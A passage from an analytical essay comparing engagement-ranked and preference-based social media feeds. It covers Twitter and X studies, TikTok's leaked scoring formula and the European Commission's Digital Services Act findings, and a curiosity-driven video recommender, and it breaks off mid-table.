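The researchers used each person's answers to build the timeline that person said they wanted. They gave a tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. In a variant, they also took half a point off any tweet that was hostile to the other political side. The effects below are all relative to the chronological timeline.

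| | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Wants such tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The last row had to improve because the researchers selected the tweets using those same answers. Improvement in the first three rows was not guaranteed, so they are better evidence that people's stated preferences differ from what engagement ranking gives them.

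However, the stated-preference timeline reduced hostility almost entirely by showing people fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. The share of political tweets attacking their opponents barely changed, at 34% in the engagement timeline and 33% in the stated-preference one. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the timelines either.

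The half-point penalty reduced attacks on opponents to 17% of political tweets. The ranking still matched what participants wanted almost as well, because the penalty only broke ties between tweets they wanted equally. A hostile tweet that someone wanted still scored 0.5, ahead of any tweet they were indifferent to. Participants said yes to nearly two thirds of the tweets, so there were often enough wanted tweets to fill the ten places without the hostile ones. A real platform would choose from a much larger pool, which could make the trade-off easier or reveal other trade-offs. About half of the study's pool came from engagement ranking, so it may have contained few polite tweets from the other side.

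### Why people reply to posts they dislike

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined whether the gap comes from how people engage. In autumn 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American users of X. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and the researchers correlated these with the values users said they held, on a scale from −1 to 1.

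The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30. But the values that the For You feed amplified from those accounts correlated negatively with the user's own (−0.15). The mismatch was worse for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts fitted people's values well, and replies did not:

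| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but the weights Twitter published in 2023 were 13.5 for a predicted reply and 0.5 for a like, a ratio of 27 to 1. If 1,000 responses consisted of 68 replies and 932 likes, the replies would contribute 918 points and the likes 466. About two thirds of the score would then come from replies, the form of engagement that reflects people's values least. A user who argues with posts they disagree with will therefore see more of them.

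The researchers call this mechanism consistent with their data but untested. The result also depends on few replies, about 65 if the 6.8% applies to the 961 acts of engagement they analysed from 149 people. Nor do a person's values show how they would rate their feed, since someone who values tradition may still enjoy posts that mock it.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. According to the summary in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. Neither change altered affective polarisation, which is how much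 more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. In the same paper's simulation of switching everyone to the chronological feed, retweets fell by 1.5 per user on average, but rose in about a third of months.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which tested new rankings rather than the chronological one. For six months around the 2024 American election, the researchers used a browser extension to test them on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. A control group kept the normal ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives. One promoted constructive posts, and another also demoted toxic ones. A third added news from reliable outlets. The last two replaced political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts that both sides would find valuable.

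Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues (2025) achieved on X in ten days by demoting polarising posts. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. So X's normal ranking was not keeping these users on the site for as long as it could have, at least on desktop computers, where the extension worked.

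People's reported experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions. Most of the decline came from adding news (−0.068) and from posts that defied stereotypes (−0.064). Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations and caused no significant decline in reported experience.

These results show that moving away from engagement ranking doesn't automatically please users. They are consistent with the Twitter audit because Stray and colleagues chose posts that might reduce polarisation, while Milli and colleagues chose posts that each person had said they wanted. Northwestern University (2026) reported more encouraging results from a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed and one that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters. The third feed reduced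 people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### Anger is not curiosity

The Twitter audit is good evidence for the first of the three claims, that engagement doesn't always match satisfaction, because it measured what people wanted separately from what they engaged with. It supports the claim for political posts but not for the feed as a whole. The Facebook documents are weaker evidence because they describe posts that staff considered unhealthy, rather than posts that users regretted seeing.

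Neither case supports the second claim, that unresolved curiosity was the cause. Milli and colleagues asked about four emotions, but not curiosity, and they didn't record whether a tweet left a question open. Anger increased most, and people can be angry with a tweet because they understand it. The people who argued under BuzzFeed's post were objecting to something they had read, not waiting for an answer.

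Experiments also support the rival explanation. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes a study that used a browser extension to estimate how toxic posts affect engagement and welfare. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment as causal evidence that toxic posts get more engagement. By 2018, Facebook was also demoting headlines that withheld information, so the posts that did well under MSI had to attract comments in some other way.

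Tweets in the chronological timelines contained 0.40 links on average, compared with 0.11 in the ranked timelines. A tweet that teases an article has to link to it, so this sort of clickbait was probably rarer in the ranked timelines. This is weak evidence, because Twitter's ranking also showed far fewer tweets from news organisations, which post many links, and because a tweet can tease without a link. Some people may also open the replies to a quarrel out of curiosity about who is winning. Researchers could separate the two explanations by rating how much tweets withhold and comparing those that are equally angry but withhold different amounts.

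The right remedy depends on the explanation. Facebook could stop rewarding angry reactions by setting their weight to zero, and X can make arguments less profitable by lowering the weight on replies. Neither change would do much about a video that keeps people watching for an answer, because they can watch without reacting or replying.

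## Short-video feeds: TikTok's ranking and the European Commission's case

TikTok can learn a great deal from people who never like, comment on or share anything, because its For You feed shows one full-screen short video at a time and the user either watches it or swipes it away. A swipe brings up another video that the app has already chosen. The tennis fan on YouTube saw a title and a thumbnail before clicking, even if they were misleading, but a TikTok user usually knows nothing about the next video until it starts playing.

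Each swipe is a bet that the next video will be better than the current one. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, compares short-video feeds to slot machines. Users don't know when or whether the next reward will come, and this uncertainty makes them more likely to continue.

The bet also takes very little time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one video in five is worth watching and that a user gives each of the others three seconds. On average she spends twelve seconds on four poor videos before she reaches a good one. If the good one lasts half a minute, she spends over two thirds of her time on videos she likes. A bad run also gives her little reason to leave, because after nine poor videos the chance that the next is good is still one in five.

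This curiosity differs from the kind a teasing headline arouses. A headline makes the reader want a particular fact, while the feed makes the user wonder what comes next. She finds out within a second or two, then wonders again at the next swipe. According to information-gap theory, curiosity needs partial knowledge, and all the user knows here is that some recent videos were good. What keeps her going may be closer to a gambler's hope than to curiosity. Either way, the feed can keep her searching even when every video is complete in itself. A swipe, like a click, shows that she wanted to see the next item before she had any chance to like it.

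The two kinds can also combine. If a clip stops just before the ending, the user has a particular question, and the next swipe might answer it.

### What the leaked formula rewards

In 2021 the *New York Times* reported on an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing had written for nontechnical colleagues. They described the company's "ultimate goal" as adding daily active users. According to Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is to keep you*, TikTok pursued this goal by optimising two related metrics, retention and time spent.

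*What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary of the newspaper's report, gives a simplified version of the formula that scores each video for each user:

Score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The *Times* didn't define the formula's terms. The formula seems to work much like X's, as the summary interprets it, with each V as a weight and E as an estimate of how long the user will watch. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, told the *Times* that most of what he had seen looked "pretty normal".

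The playtime term doesn't obviously favour clips that withhold their endings. Imagine two versions of a thirty-second clip about a man opening a locked safe. One shows the contents in its last two seconds, and the other stops before the door opens. Viewers of both versions wait for the ending, so they watch for about the same time. Afterwards, some viewers of the second version will comment to ask what was in the safe, and fewer of them will press "like" than viewers of the first.

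In the table below, a second of playtime is worth 1 point, a like 10 and a comment 30. The last term is the same for all three clips, so the table omits it. All the numbers are invented.

| | Seconds watched | P(like) | P(comment) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows what is in the safe | 25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 26.3 |
| Stops before the door opens | 25 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 27.1 |
| Part two, for people who finished part one | 29 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 30.3 |

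Withholding the ending raises the first clip's score by only 3%. Part two gains more, because people who want to know what is in the safe will watch nearly all of it. Creators therefore have little reason to withhold the ending unless they are planning a series.

Two adjustments suggested in the document would affect such a series in opposite directions. One boosts creators whose videos the user has watched before, which would help part two. The other penalises categories the user has already watched that day, to avoid boredom, which would hurt part two if the user had seen part one earlier that day. TikTok's engineers evidently anticipated attempts to game the formula, because it penalised videos that openly asked for likes. That penalty would not apply to a clip that draws comments by stopping early.

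The document is limited evidence of how TikTok works. Gizmodo noted that the *Times* hadn't shared a copy and that Gizmodo couldn't find one, although a TikTok spokesperson confirmed that the document was authentic. The published formula is simplified and omits the values of V, which largely determine the ranking. Some of the adjustments were suggestions that TikTok may never have adopted, and the document is now five years old.

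Some independent evidence suggests that viewing time mattered a lot. Earlier in 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* had created more than 100 automated accounts, each with its own interests, such as yoga or forestry. TikTok identified most of those interests in under two hours. The reporters concluded from the recommendations that TikTok gave the most weight to time spent on a video, repeat viewings and pauses. As with the simulated YouTube users, though, the experiment couldn't show why real people linger.

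### Serial clips and one-minute dramas

Serial storytelling is the clearest use of withheld endings in short video. On TikTok, people cut films and anecdotes into numbered parts. Companies such as ReelShort make dramas for the phone, with dozens of episodes of a minute or two each. An episode typically stops at a moment of suspense, such as when a character opens a letter or recognises a bride. The first few episodes are usually free, and viewers then pay or watch adverts to unlock the rest.

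A scriptwriter put the cliffhanger here on purpose, as writers of serial novels did in the nineteenth century, so we can explain it without a theory of what an algorithm has learned. A recommender might still make cliffhangers more common by showing such clips to more people, though its influence would be hard to separate from the writers' choices.

Payment doesn't show whether viewers are satisfied, because they pay for an episode before they see it. People who pay for episode eleven presumably want it more than people who merely swipe, but someone who regrets watching the first ten may still pay to learn who the father is. Someone else may find that the ending was worth the wait. Revenue and completion rates will be high in both cases, so they can't be used to tell an enjoyable serial from a tiresome one.

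A drama company could easily run a better test by cutting the same episode just before and just after the revelation, showing each version to randomly chosen viewers, and recording how many continued and how they rated the series a week later. If more viewers continued after the early cut but they rated the series lower, that would be good evidence for the first two claims, that engagement had diverged from satisfaction and that unresolved curiosity was the cause. Measured evidence of this kind is scarce, and sales figures are a poor substitute.

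### Switching videos and boredom

People mostly swipe because the current video bores them and they expect the next one to help, not because they want to find part two. In *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (2024), Tam and Inzlicht ran seven experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, to test whether swiping does relieve boredom.

They first checked that boredom makes people switch. They gave 140 American adults ten minutes with a set of boring videos and ten with a set of interesting ones. The median participant skipped eight times in the boring set and four in the interesting set.

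Next, they asked 231 students in Toronto to imagine watching with and without the ability to skip. The students expected to be more bored and less satisfied without it, and 81% said they would choose to have it.

Other students then experienced the situations the first group had imagined. In one experiment, each participant spent ten minutes watching one ten-minute video that they couldn't skip, and another ten minutes with seven five-minute videos that they could skip. The order varied between participants. Another experiment let people skip forwards and backwards within one long video. In a third, students watched YouTube, either as they normally would or by choosing one video and sticking to it. The last two experiments had older and more varied participants, and one of the two used articles instead of videos.

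Participants rated their boredom from 1 to 7:

| | Participants | Without switching | With switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted boredom | 231 students | 4.59 | 3.56 |
| Between videos | 159 students | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| Within one video | 166 students | 3.02 | 3.47 |
| Own choice on YouTube | 174 students | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| Between articles | 178 adults | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| Between videos, wider sample | 175 adults | 2.38 | 2.40 |

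The students expected switching to lower their boredom by about one point, but in the first of these viewing experiments it raised boredom by about half a point. Satisfaction also fell, from 4.34 to 3.90, and viewers found the videos less meaningful. The comparison is slightly inexact because different students made the predictions, but they came from the same university and considered the same situations.

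If these results hold, they are a problem for anyone who relies on revealed preference. Given the choice, most of the students would have picked the option that made similar students more bored. Anyone who asked users beforehand which version they preferred, or watched which one they picked, would think a feed that made switching easier was an improvement.

The effect is small, though, and not very robust. On YouTube, where people chose their own videos, switching raised boredom by only 0.16 standard deviations, and satisfaction was almost identical (5.19 without switching and 5.17 with it). In the two wider samples there was no overall difference. Their older participants may have been less used to switching, or the effect may not extend much beyond students.

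The order of the conditions mattered in those last two experiments. In the final one, people who began with the single video were less bored by it than by the switching that followed. But people who began by switching were then more bored by the single video (2.69) than they had been while switching (2.30). Tam and Inzlicht suggest that seeing many videos made people more aware of what they were missing. When participants could switch, they did report a stronger feeling that there were other videos they wanted to watch. If a feed has the same effect, an evening of swiping could make a film seem slow, and the user might return to the feed partly because it had made other things seem duller. Two unexpected order effects are weak evidence for this, and fatigue could explain some of the pattern.

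The question about other videos is also the closest these experiments came to measuring curiosity, but it concerned videos in general rather than a withheld answer. When Tam and Inzlicht asked the YouTube participants why they had switched between videos, 70% gave reasons to do with boredom, such as losing interest or hoping for something better. Leaving a video because it is dull is nearly the opposite of staying to find out how it ends. The experiments therefore offer some support for the idea that engagement can diverge from satisfaction, but none for unresolved curiosity as the cause.

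The experiments probably also understate what a good recommender can do. In most of them, the videos came in a fixed order and pilot tests had shown them to be about equally interesting, so switching couldn't lead to anything much better. TikTok uses each swipe to adjust what it shows next, so it may relieve boredom more successfully than the experiments' seven documentaries about animals and factories did.

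### Whether people endorse the time they spend

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied whether people would rather spend less time on their phones altogether, which a ten-minute experiment can't show. Their paper *Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants to use social media less for a few weeks, and gave others a tool for limiting their own future use.

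The people who had been paid kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit. The people with the tool also cut their use substantially, although they didn't have to set any limits. That is hard to explain if they were already using their phones as much as they wanted to. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

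This figure resembles the overstay in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the part of a visit that continues after the reflective self has had enough. The figure depends on the economists' model as well as their data, and TikTok was not among the apps they targeted. It also covers every reason for staying too long. Someone who sets a limit for tomorrow may be worried about serial dramas, arguments with strangers or habit, and the limit cuts their time by the same number of minutes in each case.

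In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found a different reason for unwanted use. They asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept it. The average was $59, which would usually be taken to mean that they valued TikTok a good deal. But the students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up together.

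The two answers are consistent if being the only person without TikTok is worse than nobody having it. In that case, people use the app partly because everybody else does, and many could use it heavily while wishing it didn't exist. Neither watch time nor a survey about whether a particular video was worth watching can reveal this, because a student might give every video five stars and still prefer a university without the app.

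One could describe the fear of missing out as a kind of curiosity, since people who leave will wonder what their friends are laughing at, but no single video caused that curiosity, and showing more complete videos wouldn't satisfy it. The experiment also measured the value of access to the whole platform, not the value of its ranking. If TikTok showed everyone the same popular videos in random order, students might feel just as trapped.

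### The European Commission's findings

The European Commission has argued that TikTok's design breaks the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates, including risks to users' well-being, and to take effective measures against them. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online.

Two years later, on 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary findings on addictive design in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). It named four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It said some of these features constantly reward users with new content, which fuels the urge to keep scrolling and puts their brains into "autopilot mode". It also said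 TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission thought that TikTok's screen-time reminders did little because people could easily dismiss them, and that parental controls took time and skill that parents might not have.

Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reported that TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every means available.

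The Commission issued further findings in July, about the protection of minors, and on 6 November it issued findings on the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services Act* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. The Commission was mainly concerned about repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. Pressing "not interested" may not be enough to escape the effect because, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the algorithm gives more weight to watch time than to what users explicitly say they want less of.

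That is a claim about revealed and stated preference, and the Commission has sided, understandably in this case, with stated preference. A teenager who dislikes her body may watch every second of a video about dieting, tell the app that she doesn't want any more, and get another one because the ranking gave more weight to her watch time than to her request.

TikTok again rejected the findings. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, it called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate", said they distorted how the platform works, and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission has published only its conclusions, not the internal TikTok data it says its February findings drew on.

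By mid-November 2026 all these findings were still preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators will give its views. If the Commission then confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Whether the remedies reach the ranking

The February findings mostly asked for changes to the interface, while the November findings went further:

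| Change the Commission wants | Findings | What it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Disable infinite scroll over time | February | Interface |
| Effective screen-time breaks, including at night | February | Interface |
| Adapt the recommender | February | Ranking, in some unspecified way |
| More accessible and usable controls | November | Interface, and the data that users supply |
| Rely more on explicit preferences | November | Ranking |
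| Disable viewing time as an indicator | November | Ranking |
| Test the algorithm regularly | November | Depends on what the tests measure |

The interface changes might do quite a lot to curb swiping as a bet on the next video. If the feed stopped after twenty videos, users would have a moment to decide whether to go on. A compulsory break would interrupt people who would dismiss a reminder. But anyone waiting for part two of a video will come back after the break, and the feed will still be ranked the same way.

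Disabling viewing time is the most radical of the proposals, and it could mean at least two things. TikTok might stop using the time people have spent on past videos to work out what interests them. If it made only this change, it could still rank videos by expected playtime, predicting that from likes, comments and searches. Or TikTok might stop predicting how long people will watch the next video, which would remove the playtime term from its formula. On its own, that change would still let a long look at a diet video count as a sign of interest in diets.

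If TikTok did both, it would help the teenager, but the effect on withheld endings would depend on what replaced viewing time. In the example of the locked safe, the clip that stops early beat the complete one by 27.1 to 26.3. Without the points for seconds watched, its lead grows to about 60%, at 2.1 to 1.3, because comments from frustrated viewers make up most of its score. If TikTok counted only likes, the complete clip would win by 1.0 to 0.6. The Commission's request for more weight on explicit preferences points towards a win for the complete clip, as long as TikTok doesn't treat a comment as an explicit preference.

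None of the proposals clearly covers the metric that TikTok uses to choose between versions of its feed. Engineers who could no longer use viewing time in the formula could still run A/B tests and keep whichever weights produced the most time spent. With fewer signals, this would probably work less well than before, but it would still push the ranking towards the old goal. A regulator who wanted to change the goal would have to ask what a new version must improve before TikTok releases it.

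TikTok's own account of its safeguards has a similar weakness. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the risk assessment TikTok filed for 2025. In the assessment, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm people even when each video follows the platform's rules. Its main safeguard is a set of models that avoid recommending a series of similar videos on such themes. TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

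But the evidence for the lower rating includes how many rule-breaking videos TikTok removed. Isola points out that this count doesn't show whether somebody still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme. The report also measures user controls by how many people adopt them, not by whether their feeds change. Isola argues that safeguards should be judged by whether they reduce how often and for how long people see harmful sequences.

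Some campaigners doubt that a case against one company will be enough. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, cites Amnesty International's research on feeds that led children from videos about mental health to depressive and suicidal content, and calls for binding industry-wide design rules. The EU is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which Isola says may require companies to let people switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. That would again change the interface, but companies would still decide what their recommendations are meant to achieve.

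## A video platform that made curiosity an objective

The big platforms trained their recommenders to raise clicks, replies or viewing time, and any help from curiosity was a side effect. Li and Tuzhilin's 2026 paper describes a recommender designed to arouse curiosity. It estimates how curious each video would make each user and moves the more intriguing ones up the ranking. They tested it on one of Asia's largest video-streaming platforms, and the company has since adopted it.

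On other platforms, it is hard to tell whether a recommender learned to arouse curiosity without being designed to. Here the designers included curiosity in the objective, so the question is what the extra curiosity did for users.

### How to put a number on curiosity

Li and Tuzhilin turn Loewenstein's information-gap theory into three quantities that a platform can calculate from viewing records, without asking users anything.

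The information gap, g, is the distance between a video and what the user already knows. One neural network summarises each video as a list of numbers, another turns the user's viewing history into a list of the same length, and g is the straight-line distance between the two lists. The second network is trained to make this distance predict clicks, so g measures missing knowledge but also partly forecasts engagement.

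The surrounding context, f, measures how much of the user's history lies close to the video, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who has watched forty chess videos has a high f for a new chess video and an f near 0 for an opera, even if both are equally far from her overall taste. The first few videos on a subject raise f the most.

The reference gap, τ, is the gap size the user is used to. It is the average gap of the videos she has watched, weighted towards recent ones. A week of familiar sitcoms lowers τ, and a week of exploring new genres raises it.

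Five axioms describe how these quantities should affect curiosity:

1. Curiosity depends only on g, f and τ. Two videos with the same three values make people equally curious, whatever their popularity or presentation.
2. People who know nothing around an item feel no curiosity about it. Curiosity also fades to nothing as the gap becomes enormous.
3. The more people know around an item, the smaller the gap that makes them most curious. A film scholar may wonder how two directors handled the same scene, while a newcomer needs a bigger unknown.
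4. The larger the gaps people are used to, the larger the gap that makes them most curious.
5. The gap people are used to is an average over past items, in which recent ones count more.

Infinitely many formulas satisfy these axioms. Theorem 1 narrows them down to one by adding four conditions, which Li and Tuzhilin chose largely to keep the formula simple. For instance, the peak gets higher in proportion to f, and curiosity falls away from it along a bell curve. The result is

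Curiosity = f × exp(−(g − τ(1 − f))² / 2σ²)

Curiosity is highest when g equals τ(1 − f), which we can call the preferred gap, and σ determines how quickly it falls on either side. With τ = 4 and σ = 1.2, the formula gives these values:

| Information gap | Little context (f = 0.2) | Some context (f = 0.5) | A lot of context (f = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
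| 4 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Preferred gap | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Beginners are never very curious, and the curiosity they do have is for things far from what they know, whereas experts are very curious about small gaps in their knowledge and almost indifferent to large ones.

The recommender combines this value with an ordinary prediction of relevance:

Score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × w × curiosity

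The platform chooses α. The system estimates the weight w for each user from how strongly their past engagement rose with curiosity when relevance stayed the same. Somebody who keeps clicking on intriguing videos will therefore get more of them.

### Whether the formula matches what people report

To check the formula, Li and Tuzhilin recruited 300 adults online and kept the 283 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw fifteen film recommendations, with a poster, genre and short description, and rated from 1 to 7 how curious each one made them. The films covered six sizes of gap at low and high context. A few were so far from anything participants knew that f was almost zero.

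As the second axiom requires, participants felt almost no curiosity about the films with no context (1.41 on average). They felt little more when asked to imagine a film as similar as possible to one they already loved (1.48). In between, curiosity rose and then fell as the gap grew. The gap at which it peaked depended on the participant:

| Gaps the participant was used to | Peak at low context | Peak at high context |
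|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.72 | 1.34 |
| Medium | 2.70 | 1.83 |
| Large | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The peaks move to larger gaps down each column, as the fourth axiom predicts, and to smaller gaps across each row, as the third predicts. The exact formula fits less well. It implies that if the three groups had similar amounts of context, each figure on the right should be the same fraction of the one on its left, but the actual fractions are 78%, 68% and 51%.

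The formula's scores had a correlation of 0.636 with reported curiosity, compared with 0.589 to 0.611 for three older measures based on unexpectedness, variety-seeking and an ideal level of surprise. But the 0.636 correlation relies on gap sizes that the researchers assigned when they chose the films. A platform would have to calculate the gaps from its records. With gaps calculated that way, the correlation was 0.598, slightly below two of the three older measures, though a different way of representing the films raised it to 0.621. So the survey supports the general idea much better than it supports a claim that this formula beats the alternatives.

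The test of the first axiom is the least convincing. It compared two films that had the same g, f and τ but differed in popularity and framing. Average curiosity was 1.61 for one and 1.60 for the other. On a scale that starts at 1, this means hardly anyone was curious about either film, so framing had little room to make a difference. The Upworthy experiments showed that changing a headline can change how many people click on the same article, which is hard to reconcile with an axiom that makes presentation irrelevant.

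### Earlier attempts

Researchers had already been building curiosity into recommenders. Zhao and Lee (2016), in *How Much Novelty is Relevant?*, used listening records from last.fm to estimate how much novelty each person liked, then favoured music close to that level. Abbas and Niu (2019), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, did much the same with surprise, using data on Amazon books. They measured surprise by how rarely a book's topics appear together, so a book on religion and love poems is more surprising than one on religion and the humanities. Both systems give each person a single preferred level of stimulation, whereas in Li and Tuzhilin's formula the same person can want a small gap in chess and a large one in opera. Both pairs also evaluated their systems on past records, which can't show how people would have reacted to recommendations they never received.

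Other systems in this line of work aimed for unexpectedness, meaning how far a recommendation is from what the user would expect. In *PURS*, Li, Que and colleagues (2020) tested one on the Chinese video platform Youku in late 2019. The paper's full title gives improving user satisfaction as the system's purpose, but the live test measured business results. Clicks rose by 0.80%, videos viewed per user by 3.74% and time spent by 4.63%. The researchers mostly infer satisfaction from earlier research that linked it to unexpectedness.

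### The field experiment

In 2021, Li and Tuzhilin tested the curiosity formula for a month on a platform with more than 500 million monthly users. The experiment included 516,201 users and 26,959,538 recommendations, or about 52 per user. The control group kept the company's existing recommender, which ranked videos by relevance. For the treatment group, the system added the curiosity score to that relevance score. The app looked identical to both groups.

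Adding curiosity raised the click rate by 2.75 percentage points and the share of recommended videos that people finished by 1.97 points. Viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation. Li and Tuzhilin estimate that if all the platform's users responded this way, and revenue grew in line with completed views, the company would earn an extra $101–108 million a year.

The increase in viewing time is surprisingly large, at 71 extra minutes per 100 recommendations. The average video lasts about three minutes, so the 2.75 extra clicks could account for only about 8 of those minutes, even if people watched each video to the end. The rest would have to come from people staying longer with videos they would have opened anyway, or from the system recommending longer videos. Either is possible, but the estimate deserves some caution.

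The effect also varied greatly with age. Compared with users who hadn't stated their age, the effect on clicks was 11.46 points higher among users under 30, 5.78 points higher among those aged 30 to 60, and 13.84 points lower among those over 60. Curiosity very probably reduced clicks among over-60s, although these differences between groups don't show that directly. If it hadn't, the effect on users of unstated age would have been at least 13.84 points, and the overall average could be as low as 2.75 only if over-60s received about four fifths of all recommendations. That is unlikely, because at least three quarters of the users in the experiment were 50 or younger. Li and Tuzhilin warn that curiosity can backfire with people who prefer familiar content, and advise platforms to give it less weight for them.

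They also found larger effects among users with longer viewing histories and among those who had been active recently, as their theory predicts. This is some evidence that curiosity was responsible, but it isn't very specific, because almost any personalised recommender works better with more and fresher data about someone.

An earlier experiment gives a more serious reason for doubt. Li and Tuzhilin, in *When Variety-Seeking Meets Unexpectedness*, tested a recommender on a Chinese video platform whose user numbers they describe in the same terms. That system had no curiosity score, but estimated how much each user liked variety and adjusted how unexpected its recommendations were to match.

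| | Variety-seeking, September 2020 | Curiosity, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 444,765 | 516,201 |
| Click rate | +2.29 points | +2.75 points |
| Videos finished | +4.56 points | +1.97 points |
| Viewing per recommendation | +39 seconds | +42 seconds |

The control groups differed, since the 2020 group already received some unexpected videos, so the table can't show which approach works better. It does show that a system can get gains of this size by giving people the right amount of variety. The 2021 experiment compared curiosity only with plain relevance. The platform would have needed a third group, with equally fresh recommendations chosen without f and τ, to find out whether the curiosity formula added anything specific.

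Li and Tuzhilin made such comparisons on past data. In records from Youku, the item a user chose was among the top ten recommendations 21.6% of the time with the curiosity score, 16.3% with variety-seeking and 11.3% with relevance alone, so the curiosity formula seems to capture something about what people choose. Ranking almost entirely by curiosity gave the best results on both the Youku and Yelp datasets.

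### Whether curiosity widens what people watch

Li and Tuzhilin see curiosity as a remedy for repetitive feeds. A recommender that looks for gaps could suggest something a user wouldn't have found by herself but knows enough about to want.

Their tests on past data partly support this. Variety within the list, measured as the average distance between the ten recommended items, rose from 0.20 to 0.48 on Yelp and from 0.26 to 0.38 on the film site MovieLens. But the share of recommendations that users would not have expected from their own history hardly changed, rising from 92.9% to 93.4% on Yelp and from 70.1% to 70.6% on MovieLens.

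It is also unclear whether these results carry over to the live platform, where the recommender used a simpler version of the formula so that it could respond quickly. There, f was the share of the user's last ten videos that lay within a fixed, short distance of the candidate. If none did, f was zero and so was the curiosity score. For someone who had watched two hundred chess videos in the spring and ten cookery videos since, a chess video would have a curiosity score of zero. The live score could therefore only favour videos close to one of the user's last ten. Those ten may cover several subjects, so wider viewing was still possible, but the score was unlikely to lead users to entirely new subjects. The experiment measured only clicks, completed videos and viewing time, none of which shows how wide a range of videos people watched.

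### When the system feeds on itself

Every video a user watches changes f and τ, which changes which videos the system is likely to show next. The experiment didn't measure the long-term effect, but the formula is enough to work out its direction. The calculation below is not in Li and Tuzhilin's paper.

Two of the axioms pull in opposite directions. If users get used to larger gaps, τ rises and so does the preferred gap (Axiom 4). But as they learn about a subject, f rises and the preferred gap shrinks (Axiom 3). Since the preferred gap is τ(1 − f), it grows only if

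new τ / old τ > (1 − old f) / (1 − new f)

When a video raises f from 0.2 to 0.3, τ has to rise by more than 14% to compensate, and when f goes from 0.7 to 0.8, by more than 50%. The more someone knows about a subject, the more τ has to rise for Axiom 4 to prevail.

Meanwhile τ moves slowly, because one video is only a small part of the average. Suppose that the newest video counts for a tenth of τ, roughly as in the live system, and that each video on a subject raises f for that subject by 0.1. A user starts with τ = 4 and with f = 0.2 for chess, so her preferred gap for chess is 3.2. What happens to it depends on what she watches next:

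| Next video | New τ | New f for chess | New preferred gap for chess |
|---|---|---|---|
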